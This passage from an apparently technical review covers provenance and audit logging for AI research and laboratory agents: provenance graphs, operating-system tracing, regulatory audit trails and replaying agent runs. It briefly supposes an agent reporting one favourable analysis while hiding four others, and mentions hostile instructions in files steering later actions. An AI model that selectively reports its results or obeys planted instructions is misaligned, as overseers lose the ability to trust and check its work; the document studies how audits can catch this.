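The demonstration consisted of five example queries. One traces a decision back to the original sensor data. Another retrieves the decision for layer 2, the options available and the model's stated reasoning, and a third retrieves the prompt and response behind a surprising decision. The fourth finds the later activities a decision influenced. The last traces a faulty decision backward to look for its cause and forward to find the affected layers.

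These queries show that the graph connects the right kinds of things, but there is no evidence yet that it helps people catch errors. The live link between the sensors and the simulation was unfinished, so the queries ran on a workflow that imitated the printer's. Souza and colleagues neither measured how many planted errors an investigator could find with the graph nor compared it with an ordinary log. The queries about surprising and faulty decisions also start from a problem that someone has already noticed.

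Flowcept has since become easier to query. *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that turns plain-language questions into database queries. One sample record lists the energies and molecular fragments a chemistry task used, the bond energy it generated, its start and end times, and the machine it ran on. The model mostly receives a summary of the available fields, so its prompt does not grow with the number of records. An auditor should keep the generated query with the answer, because a mistranslated question can produce a wrong answer from correct records.

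Refused actions are harder to represent because a blocked tool call produces no data for later steps to use. Aryan and Ekaputra (2026), in *Semantic Provenance and Policy-Aware Explanations for Agentic Coding Systems*, give each blocked action its own node, with the reason and the policy that applied, and also record approvals. A "why-not" query lists what the software refused and why. On their small test graphs, this query took a median of 31 milliseconds, and queries about the order of actions and their effects took about 13. They have not yet measured how accurate the answers are.

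In their graph, Aryan and Ekaputra link each action to the one before it with *wasInformedBy* to preserve the order. W3C, however, defines that relation to mean that one activity used something the other generated. Anyone who merged their graph with one from PROV-AGENT would have to track which links meant sequence and which meant dependence.

### Workflow and operating-system provenance

Scientists recorded provenance long before language-model agents existed. A workflow system runs a series of computing steps and can note what each step read and wrote. AiiDA, which is popular in computational materials science, stores these records as a provenance graph. According to *AIPOCH Open-Science*, when a user exports part of the graph, AiiDA's rules add the related nodes needed to understand that part. Souza, Skluzacek and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Lightweight Data Integration using Multi-workflow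 Provenance and Data Observability*, list Pegasus, FireWorks and Swift/T as other systems that store provenance, but only for one workflow at a time. They built Flowcept's capture method partly to connect several workflows.

*TRACEs* (2026) embeds a provenance record in every file that a Pegasus workflow produces, so the history stays with the file when someone moves or archives it. PROV has not made all these systems compatible. *ProvCards* (2026) still lists incompatible provenance mechanisms among the main problems for scientists who combine workflow engines, scripts and databases.

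Operating-system provenance works at a lower level and requires no cooperation from the application. *Provenance-Aware Storage Systems* (Muniswamy-Reddy, Holland and colleagues, 2006) describes PASS, a storage system that automatically keeps the complete ancestry of each file. The developers built it for scientists, according to *PASSing the provenance challenge* (Holland, Seltzer and colleagues, 2007), but a project outline, *PASS* (Seltzer, Holland and colleagues), mentions business compliance alongside reproducing and validating results.

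CamFlow went further in combining the two purposes. *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (Pasquier, Moyer and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a module for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, that records exchanges between running programs and objects such as files and network connections. It produces a PROV graph, which a scientist can use to recreate the conditions of an experiment or find out why two executions gave different results. A security team can use the graphs of many executions to model normal behaviour and look for departures, which may indicate an intrusion. *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* (2018) added live queries, including one to prevent data loss.

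SPADE, an open-source system from the research institute SRI International, also collects provenance from operating systems. The US defence research agency DARPA funded similar tracing in its Transparent Computing programme, which aimed to detect slow, stealthy intrusions.

These systems have been hard to maintain. Two CamFlow developers had worked on PASS and a later system, LPM, and eventually declared both unmaintainable because they could not keep up with new versions of the operating system. CamFlow was easier to update because it relies on hooks that Linux already provides for security software.

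CamFlow is good evidence that one mechanism can serve both science and security, but a single recording may not always serve both. A full recording grows without limit, so CamFlow lets each application specify what it needs. A laboratory that kept only the links needed to repeat an analysis might discard the records of network connections it would need to investigate an intrusion. *Scientific Workflows and Provenance* (2013) points out that even workflow provenance can take up more space than the input and output data combined.

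The running time that provenance capture adds is better documented. *Keeping Track of User Steering Actions in Dynamic Workflows* (2019) measured it during a sediment simulation, and *ProvLight* (2023) compared several capture systems on small devices and cloud servers. Souza, Skluzacek and colleagues tested Flowcept on the Summit supercomputer with artificial tasks that only waited for 1 or 30 seconds.

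| Source | Test | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| *Keeping Track of User Steering Actions in Dynamic Workflows* | Simulation using about 17 days of processor time | 0.3% for provenance, 1.49% for extracting data |
| Souza and colleagues (Flowcept) | 10,000 to 100,000 tasks on up to 1,680 processor cores | Near 0%, at most 1.7% |
| *ProvLight* | ProvLight on 8 to 64 small devices | 1.54 to 1.57% |
| *ProvLight* | ProvLake, an older system, on cloud servers | 1.71% for half-second tasks, 0.26% for five-second tasks |
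| Pasquier and colleagues (CamFlow) | Postmark, a benchmark with many small file operations | Up to 11% |

The relative overhead of recording is highest when tasks are short. Flowcept's 1.7% overhead came from the test with the most one-second tasks and the most processors. Since model calls take seconds, recording the inputs and outputs of tool calls should add little overhead to a research agent's run. Recording at the operating-system level could add noticeably more if the agent's code opens many small files. These are extrapolations, since none of the tests involved a language-model agent.

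### Dependency explosion

A greater difficulty is that the graph can contain too many links. Suppose a web browser stays open all day, loads 100 pages and then saves 10 files. The operating system can record what went in and out of the browser but not which page each file came from. To avoid missing a real link, the provenance software links every file to every page, creating 1,000 links when perhaps only 10 are correct. *HADES* (2024), which presents a system for detecting attacks on company networks, calls this dependency explosion: each input to a long-running process counts as a cause of all its later outputs.

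CamFlow makes a similar assumption about memory shared by several programs. It can't detect when a program writes to that memory, so it treats anything that reaches the program as having reached the shared memory too. In security work, the resulting graphs can have more than a million links, according to *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025).

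One remedy is to divide a long-running process into smaller units and assume that an output depends only on inputs in the same unit. *After the Breach* (2024) calls this the traditional approach. Other methods search the graph for suspicious paths. Some assume that an attacker will act quickly, so a patient attacker can evade them. The survey *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (2020) concluded that such algorithms can only reduce the problem and that solving it requires recording in finer detail. *SherAgent* (2026) found that existing investigation tools still retained many irrelevant nodes.

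Research agents have the same problem in two places. A Python interpreter that stays open for a whole session accumulates data from every file the agent has loaded, and the model's context accumulates text, any of which could affect the next output. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026), which is about deleting information from a model's conversation history, therefore links each reply to every message in the model's context. To limit the number of links, its method gives the model only a relevant subset of the earlier messages. *CausalFlow* (2026), a method for diagnosing failed runs, treats each step as depending on all earlier steps.

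If each of a run's n steps depends on all earlier ones, the graph has n(n − 1)/2 links, and its longest chain has n − 1. The dye campaign's 465 tool calls would have 107,880 links. Zhao points out that both formulas depend only on n, so such a graph holds no information about dependence beyond the length of the run. In the hospital example, a backward query from the odds ratio would return everything in the log up to event 27.

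These broad links can still be useful in a safety audit. The failure of specification 3 may well have prompted the agent to try a simpler model, even though no data passed from one fit to the other. A hostile instruction in a file could also influence an export many steps later. To rule that out, an auditor has to consider everything in the context. A scientist who wants to recompute 0.86 needs only the code and data that went into the calculation. A graph could serve both by using separate link types for "was in the context" and "went into the calculation".

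The graph would still be large, and searching it takes time, which matters if software has to check an action's history before allowing it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) suggests recording full provenance for high-risk actions and a summary for the rest. This would suit an overseer better than a scientist, whose result may depend on a harmless-looking step such as removing duplicate rows.

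### Recovering links after a run

Many existing logs have no dependency links, so several recent systems try to add them afterwards. Wu and colleagues' AgentTrails extracts identifying strings, such as file names, web addresses and database identifiers, from the result of each tool call. If a later call's arguments contain an exact match, AgentTrails links the two calls. It then records weaker signs of reuse, such as a shared value or column name, as candidate links. A language model may propose changes to the graph, but the software rejects any that refer to missing nodes or run backwards in time. The three kinds of link remain distinguishable, so a reader can choose to trust only the exact matches.

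In a physics run, the reconstructed graph showed that the agent calculated a constant for the hydrogen atom from several separately obtained quantities, then used it to calculate two energies and a final frequency. In the original log, these steps were scattered among other calls. To measure accuracy, Wu and colleagues have marked 234 correct links by hand in 10 runs, but they have not finished the full evaluation.

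Exact matching would link the hospital's export to event 36 because both name results.csv. Unless it also compared hashes, it would make the same link even if another program had overwritten the file in between. If the agent had typed "0.86" into a report without naming a file, the link would be based on a matching number, which could be a coincidence.

Other systems use different kinds of evidence to link events. *AgentTrace* (2026) links consecutive actions by the same agent, messages between agents, and actions that share a variable. Links between consecutive actions preserve the time order but are weak evidence of dependence. *SearchAtlas* (2026) is stricter and links steps of a search agent's run only where there is a visible sign of reuse, such as a repeated snippet or a visited page. *EDGE* (2026), which traces errors in groups of agents, goes beyond the log and tests candidate links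 by replacing the content of a step to see whether this affects a later error. This gives stronger evidence of cause and effect, but it is impractical when the step used up a laboratory sample.

Zhao proposes labelling each link by how it became known. A link is *observed* if the log shows the access, *declared* if extra logging recorded it, and *inferred* if it rests on an assumption. Even observed links can be imprecise. In one collection of database tasks, the log did not show which earlier read a change relied on, so Zhao linked each change to every earlier read.

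Zhao also tested whether the recovered links help to predict which runs fail. Adding features of the graph to counts of steps, tool calls, decisions and agents improved prediction in three of six collections of agent runs, although the gain depended on the statistical model and the choice of tasks. Zhao then rewired the graphs so that each step kept its number of links but the links pointed to different earlier steps. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, prediction in the database collection scored 0.619 with the counts alone, 0.665 with the real graph and 0.654 with the rewired one. After correction for multiple tests, the real graphs were not significantly better than the rewired ones in any of the six collections.

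This result is narrow, partly because two of the four graph features Zhao used cannot change when the links move. A link can also be correct, and useful to someone repeating an analysis, without predicting failure. Still, the result is a good reason not to trust a reconstructed graph just because it predicts failures well. Wu and colleagues have begun a more relevant test for reproducibility and auditing, comparing the links with a hand-checked answer.

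### Linking events to scientific claims

A graph of files and tool calls has no node for a scientific claim such as "phone calls reduce readmission among patients over 65", although the claim is the part of the paper that most readers care about. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each claim its own entry in the log. The claim would have an identifier, as datasets and drafts do, and a link to its evidence. Where possible, the link would specify the field the agent read, the value it found there and why that value supports the claim. A separate entry would record the verdict of the person or system that checked the claim.

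Yin and colleagues record derivation separately from support, because a sentence can come from an earlier draft without any data to support it. In one of their examples, a draft contains the figure 87.4, but the table it cites has 84.7. In an ordinary log, a reviewer might miss this mismatch among thousands of events. With their format, the reviewer could list all claims that failed a check, then follow the links to the table and to the draft that introduced the error. If someone later corrects the claim, the old version stays in the log.

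The hospital's claim would pass such a check because it would link to the row in results.csv with an odds ratio of 0.86 and p = 0.03, and the numbers would match. To discover the other four specifications, a reviewer would need a record of what the agent or researcher discarded. Yin and colleagues include such a record in their minimum requirements, along with approvals, safety stops and other human interventions. If a laboratory adopted only the links between claims and evidence, its reported numbers would be easier to check, but selective reporting would be as hard to detect as before.

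Yin and colleagues have proposed this format but have not yet tested whether it helps. They suggest giving reviewers AI-generated papers with and without these records and measuring how quickly the reviewers find unsupported claims and whether they agree on what went wrong. The format is meant to work alongside existing standards. OpenTelemetry would hold the details of model and tool calls, and the final graph would be available in PROV. Yin and colleagues think the hardest open question is how finely to divide the work. An entry for every scratch file would overwhelm a reviewer, so they suggest basic identifiers and hashes for most items and detailed evidence links for selected claims. Someone still has to select those claims, and if the agent in the hospital study did so, it might well choose only the one it had reported.

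## Records of agents that run laboratory instruments

The log of a laboratory agent has to describe the physical conditions of each measurement as well as the commands and files. A hash identifies a data file exactly, but it can't identify the sample that the file describes. Someone who doubts the hospital's odds ratio can go back to the same rows of discharges.csv, but the sample behind an old chromatogram may have decayed or been used up in the first measurement, so nobody can repeat exactly that measurement.

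### What physical work adds to a log

*Beyond FAIR Data* (Kalinin, Slautin and colleagues, 2026) separates a sample's identity from its state, because cleaning, heating or repeated electrical switching can change a specimen without changing its label. In PROV, each state would be its own entity.

The condition of the instrument also affects what a command does. Kalinin and colleagues work with atomic force microscopes, which scan a surface with a fine tip on a flexible arm. Tips wear out and arms differ in stiffness, so the same setting can have a different physical meaning from one probe to the next. The log therefore needs to record the probe's identity and latest calibration along with the agent's commands.

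Temperature, humidity, vibration and power supply can all affect a result without the agent having any information about them. Kalinin and colleagues cite a study by Nega and colleagues, who went back through 8,470 robotic crystal-growing experiments and could find that the outcome depended on humidity only because the humidity data existed. They followed this up with 1,296 targeted experiments.

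Instruments tend to save finished measurements and discard the rest. Kalinin and colleagues want the log to include preview scans, failed calibrations, aborted measurements, warnings and emergency stops as well. Scientists can use these records to learn which conditions don't work, and auditors can use them to find near misses.

They also propose a separate safety module that would check each command against the state of the instrument and probe, the sample type and past failures, and would log the commands it refused. An auditor judging a refusal later would need to know the limit that applied at the time, since a voltage that is safe for one sample may ruin another. In biological work, the limits may also cover which organisms the agent can handle.

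The log should identify who or what controlled each action. This could be a person, the instrument's own feedback system, a fixed script, an optimisation program, a trained control policy, an agent or a combination of these.

### The microscope archive

Kalinin and colleagues tested how much of this they could recover from ordinary files. They used a microscope archive of 118,298 records from 2023 to 2026. Of these, 32,677 were images and nearly all the rest were spectroscopy measurements, which test how a spot on the surface responds. They reconstructed 1,223 sessions by treating any gap of more than an hour as the end of a session.

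Only about 20% of the records could be assigned to a material, based on folder names that users had chosen. Users worked on each material for weeks or months at a time, so an apparent trend over time in a setting may only reflect a change of sample. There is no way to check this for the unlabelled records.

The archive had no probe identifiers either, so Kalinin and colleagues looked for sudden jumps in the calibration values. They found 360 distinct periods when they counted changes of at least 25% as jumps, and 489 when they lowered the threshold to 15%. These periods are only candidates for separate probes, because a recalibration can look like a new probe and a swap for a nearly identical probe leaves no jump. Probe state also affected the scientific analysis. Across the whole archive, the probe's resonance frequency could seem to depend on temperature, but within the main frequency bands,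 temperature explained at most 6% of the variation.

No record showed whether a person or a script was running the microscope. About half of the measuring time fell outside 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., which suggests a lot of unattended work but doesn't establish who or what was in control. Kalinin and colleagues inferred this from the timing of the measurements, since scripts tend to measure at regular intervals, while people stop to look at images and change settings. The researchers classed a session as automated if at least half of its measurements belonged to long, regular batches and the operator's settings changed in no more than 40% of steps.

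This is a sensible way to separate scripts from people, although the archive contains nothing to check the labels against. It would probably work badly for language-model agents, which take a variable amount of time to respond and often change the settings, so many of their sessions would be labeled manual.

Among the sessions classed as manual, the most time-consuming activity was the retry, in which the operator took the same image again with different settings. Retries made up 18.8% of the measurements and 31.8% of the measuring time. Before each retry, somebody presumably judged the previous image inadequate, but the archive does not record what was wrong with it. The archive also has no record of adjustments made without saving an image.

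### Sample, instrument and decision traces

Kalinin and colleagues propose recording three linked histories. The sample trace records the specimen and everything done to it. The instrument trace records the measuring system, including its probe, calibration and actions. The decision trace records what people or software chose to do next. The three do not need to share one clock, since a sample may change over weeks and an instrument within milliseconds, but a reader must be able to start from a measurement and find both the state of the sample at the time and the decision that led to the measurement.

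In the dye campaign, the sample trace would contain the recipe for each well and the time since mixing. The instrument trace would contain the injections and the instrument method, and the decision trace would contain the agent's reason for measuring one well before another. Someone repeating the chemistry would rely most on the sample and instrument traces. An auditor would probably start with the decision trace, then use the instrument trace to check that the instrument did what the agent requested.

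The three histories often belong to different people. According to Kalinin and colleagues, shared facilities usually keep the instrument files, while users keep the details of the samples they bring. These records are difficult to link afterwards, so the facility and the user need to agree on sample identifiers before the work starts.

For an agent, each entry in the decision trace would include the goal, the evidence, the options it considered, the action it chose, any safety check or human override, and the outcome. Kalinin and colleagues would ask people to explain only important choices, such as modifying a sample or stopping an experiment, and not every turn of a knob. Routine automated work may not need many entries either. One session in the archive had 671 events, which formed 215 cycles of observing, intervening and observing again, all under one unchanged policy that a single entry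 could explain.

An experiment is hard to repeat without a record of who or what controlled the instrument. Another laboratory can copy a script that measured every point on a grid, but if an expert picked the points that looked interesting, anyone repeating the work needs to know that, because the choice may have biased the results. Comparing the performance of agents and people also requires knowing which of them ran each session.

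The gap is just as serious for a safety audit. A laboratory might allow its staff to raise the voltage above a certain level but forbid its agent to do so. An auditor could not apply that rule without knowing whether a person or the agent gave the command. A label for the whole session would not be enough, because a person can take over halfway through.

### An audit of agents at an X-ray beamline

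In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) recorded the evidence for decisions from the start. They worked at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, using a synchrotron, an accelerator that produces intense X-rays. In three sessions totalling more than 50 active hours, a team of agents mapped films of tiny crystals packed in regular patterns. One scientist guided a lead agent, which directed four specialist agents for operating the instrument, analysing data, planning measurements and reporting. The system ran on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and saved every message between the scientist and the agents and among the agents.

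An optimisation program chose each measurement position, using settings that the agents wrote and adjusted. For each position, the program wrote a sequence number and coordinates to a file. A second program moved the sample, took the X-ray image and logged it under that number, and a third added the analysis under the same number. The shared number links each choice to its measurement and result, so nobody has to guess the match from timestamps. Control was split between the program, the agent that configured it, and the scientist, who had often asked for that configuration.

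After the sessions, an audit pipeline turned the transcripts into a history of decisions. Claude Opus 5.5 did the labelling, in several passes with differently worded prompts:

1. Two raters labelled the purpose of each message without seeing who had sent it.
2. Two further passes listed the ideas, decisions, findings and corrections in the relevant messages. If only one pass found an item, two of three verifiers had to confirm it.
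3. The pipeline linked each decision to the ideas and evidence behind it. It linked each correction to the original mistake, to the message that first caught it and to the fix. Two of three verifiers had to accept each link.
4. It then searched for the outcome of each idea and correction, such as whether the team adopted, postponed or rejected the idea.
5. Where possible, it connected decisions to the resulting changes in the code and to later findings. The transcripts contained the old and new text of each edit made with the agents' editing tools, with its author and time.

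In one such chain, the scientist noticed an extra peak in measurement 460. The lead agent passed the question to the analysis agent, whose first script missed the peak. The analysis agent then looked at a plot, wrote a second script and found the peak, which the team used to guide later measurements.

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 1,362 | 1,881 | 1,551 |
| Ideas, decisions, findings and corrections | 1,329 | 1,962 | 1,550 |
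| Decisions made by the scientist | 38% | 31% | 35% |
| Decisions made by the lead agent | 53% | 58% | 58% |
| Decisions that drew on someone else's input | 52% | 44% | 49% |
| Corrections involving at least two participants | 61% | 68% | 59% |
| Contributions about method or science | 46% | 56% | 61% |

"Someone else" and "participants" include agents. Most of the remaining contributions were about running the system, which took up more of the first session because the team was still setting it up.

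The scientist's share of the ideas depends heavily on whether messages or individual ideas are counted. The scientist wrote 58 to 72% of the messages sent mainly to propose an idea, but proposed only 20 to 21% of the individual ideas. The lead agent proposed many ideas in messages that had other main purposes. In the third session, it sent 42 messages mainly to propose ideas, but proposed 283 ideas in total. A description of an agent's part in a paper could therefore be badly wrong if it relied on message counts.

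Some of the corrections show why a log should include measured values as well as settings and nominal values, which can be wrong. In the third session, the configuration allowed the sample to move in steps as small as 0.01 mm, and the lead agent confirmed the setting. The scientist noticed on a plot that the measured positions still lay on a 0.05 mm grid, and the planning agent then fixed the code. Earlier, the scientist had given the nominal distance from the sample to the detector, and the analysis agent showed from a calibration measurement that it was inaccurate.

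### How reliable the audit was

Luthra and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The pipeline's own raters scored at least 0.86, but they were the same model with different prompts and could easily share mistakes. A more useful comparison is with two human annotators on 60 messages, including 17 chosen because they were hard. On the purpose of a message, the annotators scored only 0.47 with each other, and the pipeline scored 0.44 with one and 0.48 with the other. The annotators' initials match those of two of the paper's authors, so they may not have been independent of the study.

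Two OpenAI models also checked the chains of events, accepting a chain only if every link was right, including who got the credit. They confirmed 79% and 84% of the correction chains, and 84% and 87% of a sample of decision chains. One human annotator confirmed 18 of 21 correction chains but only 8 of 13 random decision chains. When Luthra and colleagues kept only the chains that both OpenAI models accepted, the share of decisions drawing on someone else's input fell from 42–52% to 37–46%, while the share of corrections involving several participants hardly changed.

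The overall pattern therefore seems fairly reliable, though individual attributions may be wrong. This matters more to a safety auditor, who may need to know who approved a particular motor movement, than to someone studying how people and agents work together. The auditor should use the pipeline to find the relevant messages and then read them.

The pipeline also has no category for permissions. At the beamline, safety depended mainly on limits built into the motors, and the scientist could cut the agents' connection by closing one program. The operating agent asked before even slightly changing a sample's name. If the motor limits stopped a command, the audit would show it only if someone mentioned it in a message. The scientist could also type commands directly into the beamline's control software, and these would not appear in the agents' transcripts. A safety audit would therefore also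 need the instrument's own log.

The logging was careful, but the model's reasoning-effort setting for the first session is listed as "not logged". Luthra and colleagues caution that their findings come from one scientist using one agent platform at one beamline, and may not apply to other teams.

### Audit trails under Part 11

Companies that make and test medicines have kept records of this kind for decades. In the United States, the main rule on electronic records is Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which took effect in 1997. It covers electronic records that other Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules require, such as the rules on drug manufacturing and clinical trials, so it doesn't apply to records from most university microscopes.

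The current text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, requires organisations to validate their systems, restrict access to authorised people and be able to produce complete copies for inspectors. It also requires secure, computer-generated audit trails that independently record when an operator creates, changes or deletes a record. The edition from the government's publishing office, GPO (2012), also requires that changes not hide earlier entries.

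According to IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, the FDA uses discretion in enforcing certain Part 11 provisions on validation and audit trails, although the underlying rules on drugs and trials still apply. The FDA's guidance on the scope of Part 11 describes complaints that strict readings would raise costs and discourage new technology.

For clinical trials, FDA's *Electronic Systems, Electronic Records, and Electronic Signatures in Clinical Investigations* (2024) addresses the question that the microscope archive left open. JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Use of Part 11 Electronic Systems* explains that the audit trail should connect each piece of data to an originator with authority to enter, change or transmit it. The originator can be a person, a system or a device, according to a summary by the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe). An agent could presumably count as a system, but its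 log would still have to distinguish the agent from the scripts and optimisation programs it starts.

### The ALCOA principles

Inspectors often summarise good record-keeping as ALCOA: records should be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. ALCOA+ adds that they should be complete, consistent, enduring and available.

Agent logs are usually contemporaneous, because software writes each entry as the event happens. They may not be attributable, for example when an agent works through a researcher's account. The original record can also be lost when an agent fills its context window and replaces earlier text with a summary. The lead agent did this 21 times in the second X-ray session. Luthra and colleagues still had the full transcripts, but a harness that saved only the current context would have lost the original messages.

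The original record from a laboratory instrument is its raw data, not the agent's description of that data. A complete record also includes failed and aborted measurements.

### EU Annex 11 and Annex 22

Annex 11 of the European Union's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP) for medicines covers computer systems. Under the current version, which dates from June 2011, manufacturers should consider, according to risk, automatically recording relevant changes and deletions. They should also document the reason for each change or deletion and review these audit trails regularly. In July 2025, the European Commission published a proposed replacement, along with a revised Chapter 4 on documentation and a new Annex 22 on AI. The proposed Annex 11 is 19 pages long, compared with the current five, according to Maruccia's *EU GMP Annex 11 Ch.4 & Annex 22*.

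Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* explains that the draft covers AI uses that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For these uses it accepts only models that stay fixed after training and always give the same output for the same input, which would exclude language models. Generative AI could still do less critical work if qualified people checked that its output was suitable.

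That restriction may not remain in the final text. The draft received about 1,300 comments, and GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) is reconsidering the restriction and held a workshop in summer 2026 on possible safeguards. None of the three texts is final, and Pharmaceutical Online's *How Roche Is Building A Unified Data Governance Launchpad* still described them all as works in progress on 25 November. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) set the last quarter of 2026 as the target for sending the texts to the Commission, and EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting in June, put publication of Annex 22 in early 2027.

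Under the draft, a manufacturer that tests a model less because a person will check its output must also record those checks and monitor how consistently the person performs. Depending on the risk, this could mean reviewing every output.

Sachin Bhandari, the consultant who wrote the Pharmaceutical Online article on the draft, gives an example of why single reviews may not be enough. A client used an AI tool to rate the risk of manufacturing problems, and its quality team approved each rating, which looked plausible to the person reviewing it. Months of results showed that the tool had never rated a problem at one site as high-risk, though some deserved it. The tool had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, while this site did packaging.

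### Requirements that agent logs often miss

The raised injection limit in the dye campaign shows how an ordinary agent log differs from a regulated one. A Part 11 audit trail would record the old and new limits, the time of the change and the account that made it, and Annex 11 would also call for the reason. An auditor would then have most of the information missing from the record of that episode.

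Under the rules, the audit trail should also be independent of the operator. An agent that writes its own laboratory notebook is both operator and record-keeper, so the harness or the instrument should keep a separate record. A laboratory could also validate the logging, for instance by deliberately aborting a measurement and checking that the log contains it.

Approvals are another weak point. OpenTelemetry's April 2026 conventions had no standard name for them. Draft Annex 22 would have manufacturers keep records of human checks and monitor the people doing them. A research laboratory could adopt this practice by logging what each reviewer saw and decided, and how often they rejected the agent's work. A long run of approvals may mean that the agent's work is excellent or that the reviewer has stopped reading the requests.

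A research agent's log could follow these rules and still have gaps. Part 11's audit trail covers the creation, change and deletion of records, so it need not include options the agent considered and dropped. A laboratory could comply with Part 11 and still be unable to explain why its agent measured one sample and skipped the next.

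## Repeating an agent's work from its log

Suppose a statistician at another hospital doubts the readmission result and has the full log. The statistician could replay the recorded run, rerun the saved script for specification 4, or give the same question to a fresh agent. People call all three "reproducing" the work, but each needs different records and tests something different.

| | What the log must hold | What success shows | What it leaves open |
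|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Every model and tool output, matched to the exact request | The log is complete enough to rebuild the run | Whether the recorded outputs were correct or typical |
| Re-running the code | Final script, input files, software environment, random seeds | The reported numbers follow from that script and data | Why the agent chose that script, and what else it tried |
| Re-execution | Task, prompts, tool definitions, model version and settings, starting state of files and databases | The agent tends to reach the same conclusion | Whether the conclusion is true, since the runs may share a mistake |

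### Replay with recorded outputs

During a replay, the harness runs again but the model and the tools do not. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes how this works in ActiveGraph, an open-source system for running agents. During the original run, ActiveGraph hashes each model request, including the messages, model name and tool definitions, and saves the response under that hash. It saves tool results in a similar way. When the harness makes the same request during a replay, it gets the saved response. A replay therefore costs very little and can't repeat actions such as sending an email or injecting a sample.

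Replay from saved responses works only if the harness behaves identically each time. If its code reads the clock or draws its own random number, it may produce a request that has no saved response. ActiveGraph's strict mode compares the new events with the recorded ones and stops at the first difference. Its permissive mode makes a fresh call whenever a request has changed, so the result can mix recorded and new outputs. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes another recorder, which ends a replay with an error if anything diverges, the safer default when the replay is used as evidence.

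A successful strict replay shows that the log contains every outside input the harness needed. Nakajima takes this as proof that the run is reproducible, but that is true only in this narrow sense. A replay of the hospital run would return the odds ratio of 0.86 even if the statistics library had miscalculated it.

Saved responses also let a user branch a new run off an old one. If someone changes one setting at step 150 of a 200-step run, only the steps from there on need new model calls. The statistician could branch just before event 27, tell the agent to adjust for previous admissions, and see what it reports.

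### Re-running the final code

Re-running a saved script usually involves no language model, so it is the closest of the three to ordinary computational reproducibility. *AIPOCH Open-Science* reports a test on a saved session about whether trials on glioblastoma, a brain cancer, had results available in a registry. The agent's script excluded 13 of 93 records. Running it offline on the saved registry data reproduced both result tables byte for byte. The rerun did not test the agent's search or its reasons for excluding the 13 records.

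Reruns often fail for mundane reasons. The AIPOCH developers cite a large study of notebooks (files that combine code with its output) from biomedical papers, in which software dependencies and running conditions often caused failures. Recording library versions would prevent some of these failures. But even a perfect rerun of specification 4 can't reveal the four unreported specifications.

### Re-execution with a fresh agent

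Re-execution tests the agent's choices as well as its code, but a single attempt is weak evidence. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models in two harnesses on 500 software tasks, ten times per configuration. The overall success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs with the same setup, depending on the configuration.

Results on individual tasks varied far more. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. If a second run of such an agent fails, the first may still have succeeded. The best of the three agents tested solved 63.5% on average and 49.1% all five times. All three were open-weight models from 2025 (models whose files anyone can download), and current models may be more consistent.

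### Why the same prompt gives different text

A language model assigns a score to every possible next token. At temperature 0, the software always picks the highest-scoring token, so the choice is not random. The same prompt can still give different text because the scores can change slightly between runs.

The scores come from long sums of numbers that the computer stores with limited precision, and rounding makes the total depend on the order of addition. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0 because rounding discards the 0.1, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

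The order changes mainly because of batching. A server processes requests from several users together, and the fastest way to divide up a sum depends on how many requests there are. The number of other users can therefore alter the last digits of a token's score, which can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied. The lab argues that the common explanation, that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, does not apply to ordinary model inference. It found that repeating one multiplication 1,000 times on the same data always gave an identical result. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that outputs could also change with the number and version of the graphics processors (GPUs) running the model.

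To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times, so two answers picked at random would match less than 8% of the time. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, Feynman's birthplace was "Queens, New York" in 992 answers and "New York City" in the other 8. When the lab switched to batch-invariant operations, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

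### The state and cost of deterministic inference

vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for running models, now have deterministic modes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced SGLang's mode in the same month as the Feynman experiment and built on the work behind that experiment.

These modes do not yet work for every model. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested two configurations of each program to see whether token scores stayed identical to the last bit when the server batched requests, split prompts or reused earlier computation differently. Three of the four configurations matched in every comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, but all four had mismatches in every type of test with Gemma 3 4B. A mismatch in the scores can change the text, but does not always do so.

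Qin and colleagues built their own system, Vosti, with machine-checked proofs that such variations cannot change the scores. It matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. The guarantee covers a single GPU and a fixed configuration, not different hardware, compilers or number formats. A laboratory that replaces its GPUs may therefore get different text from an old prompt.

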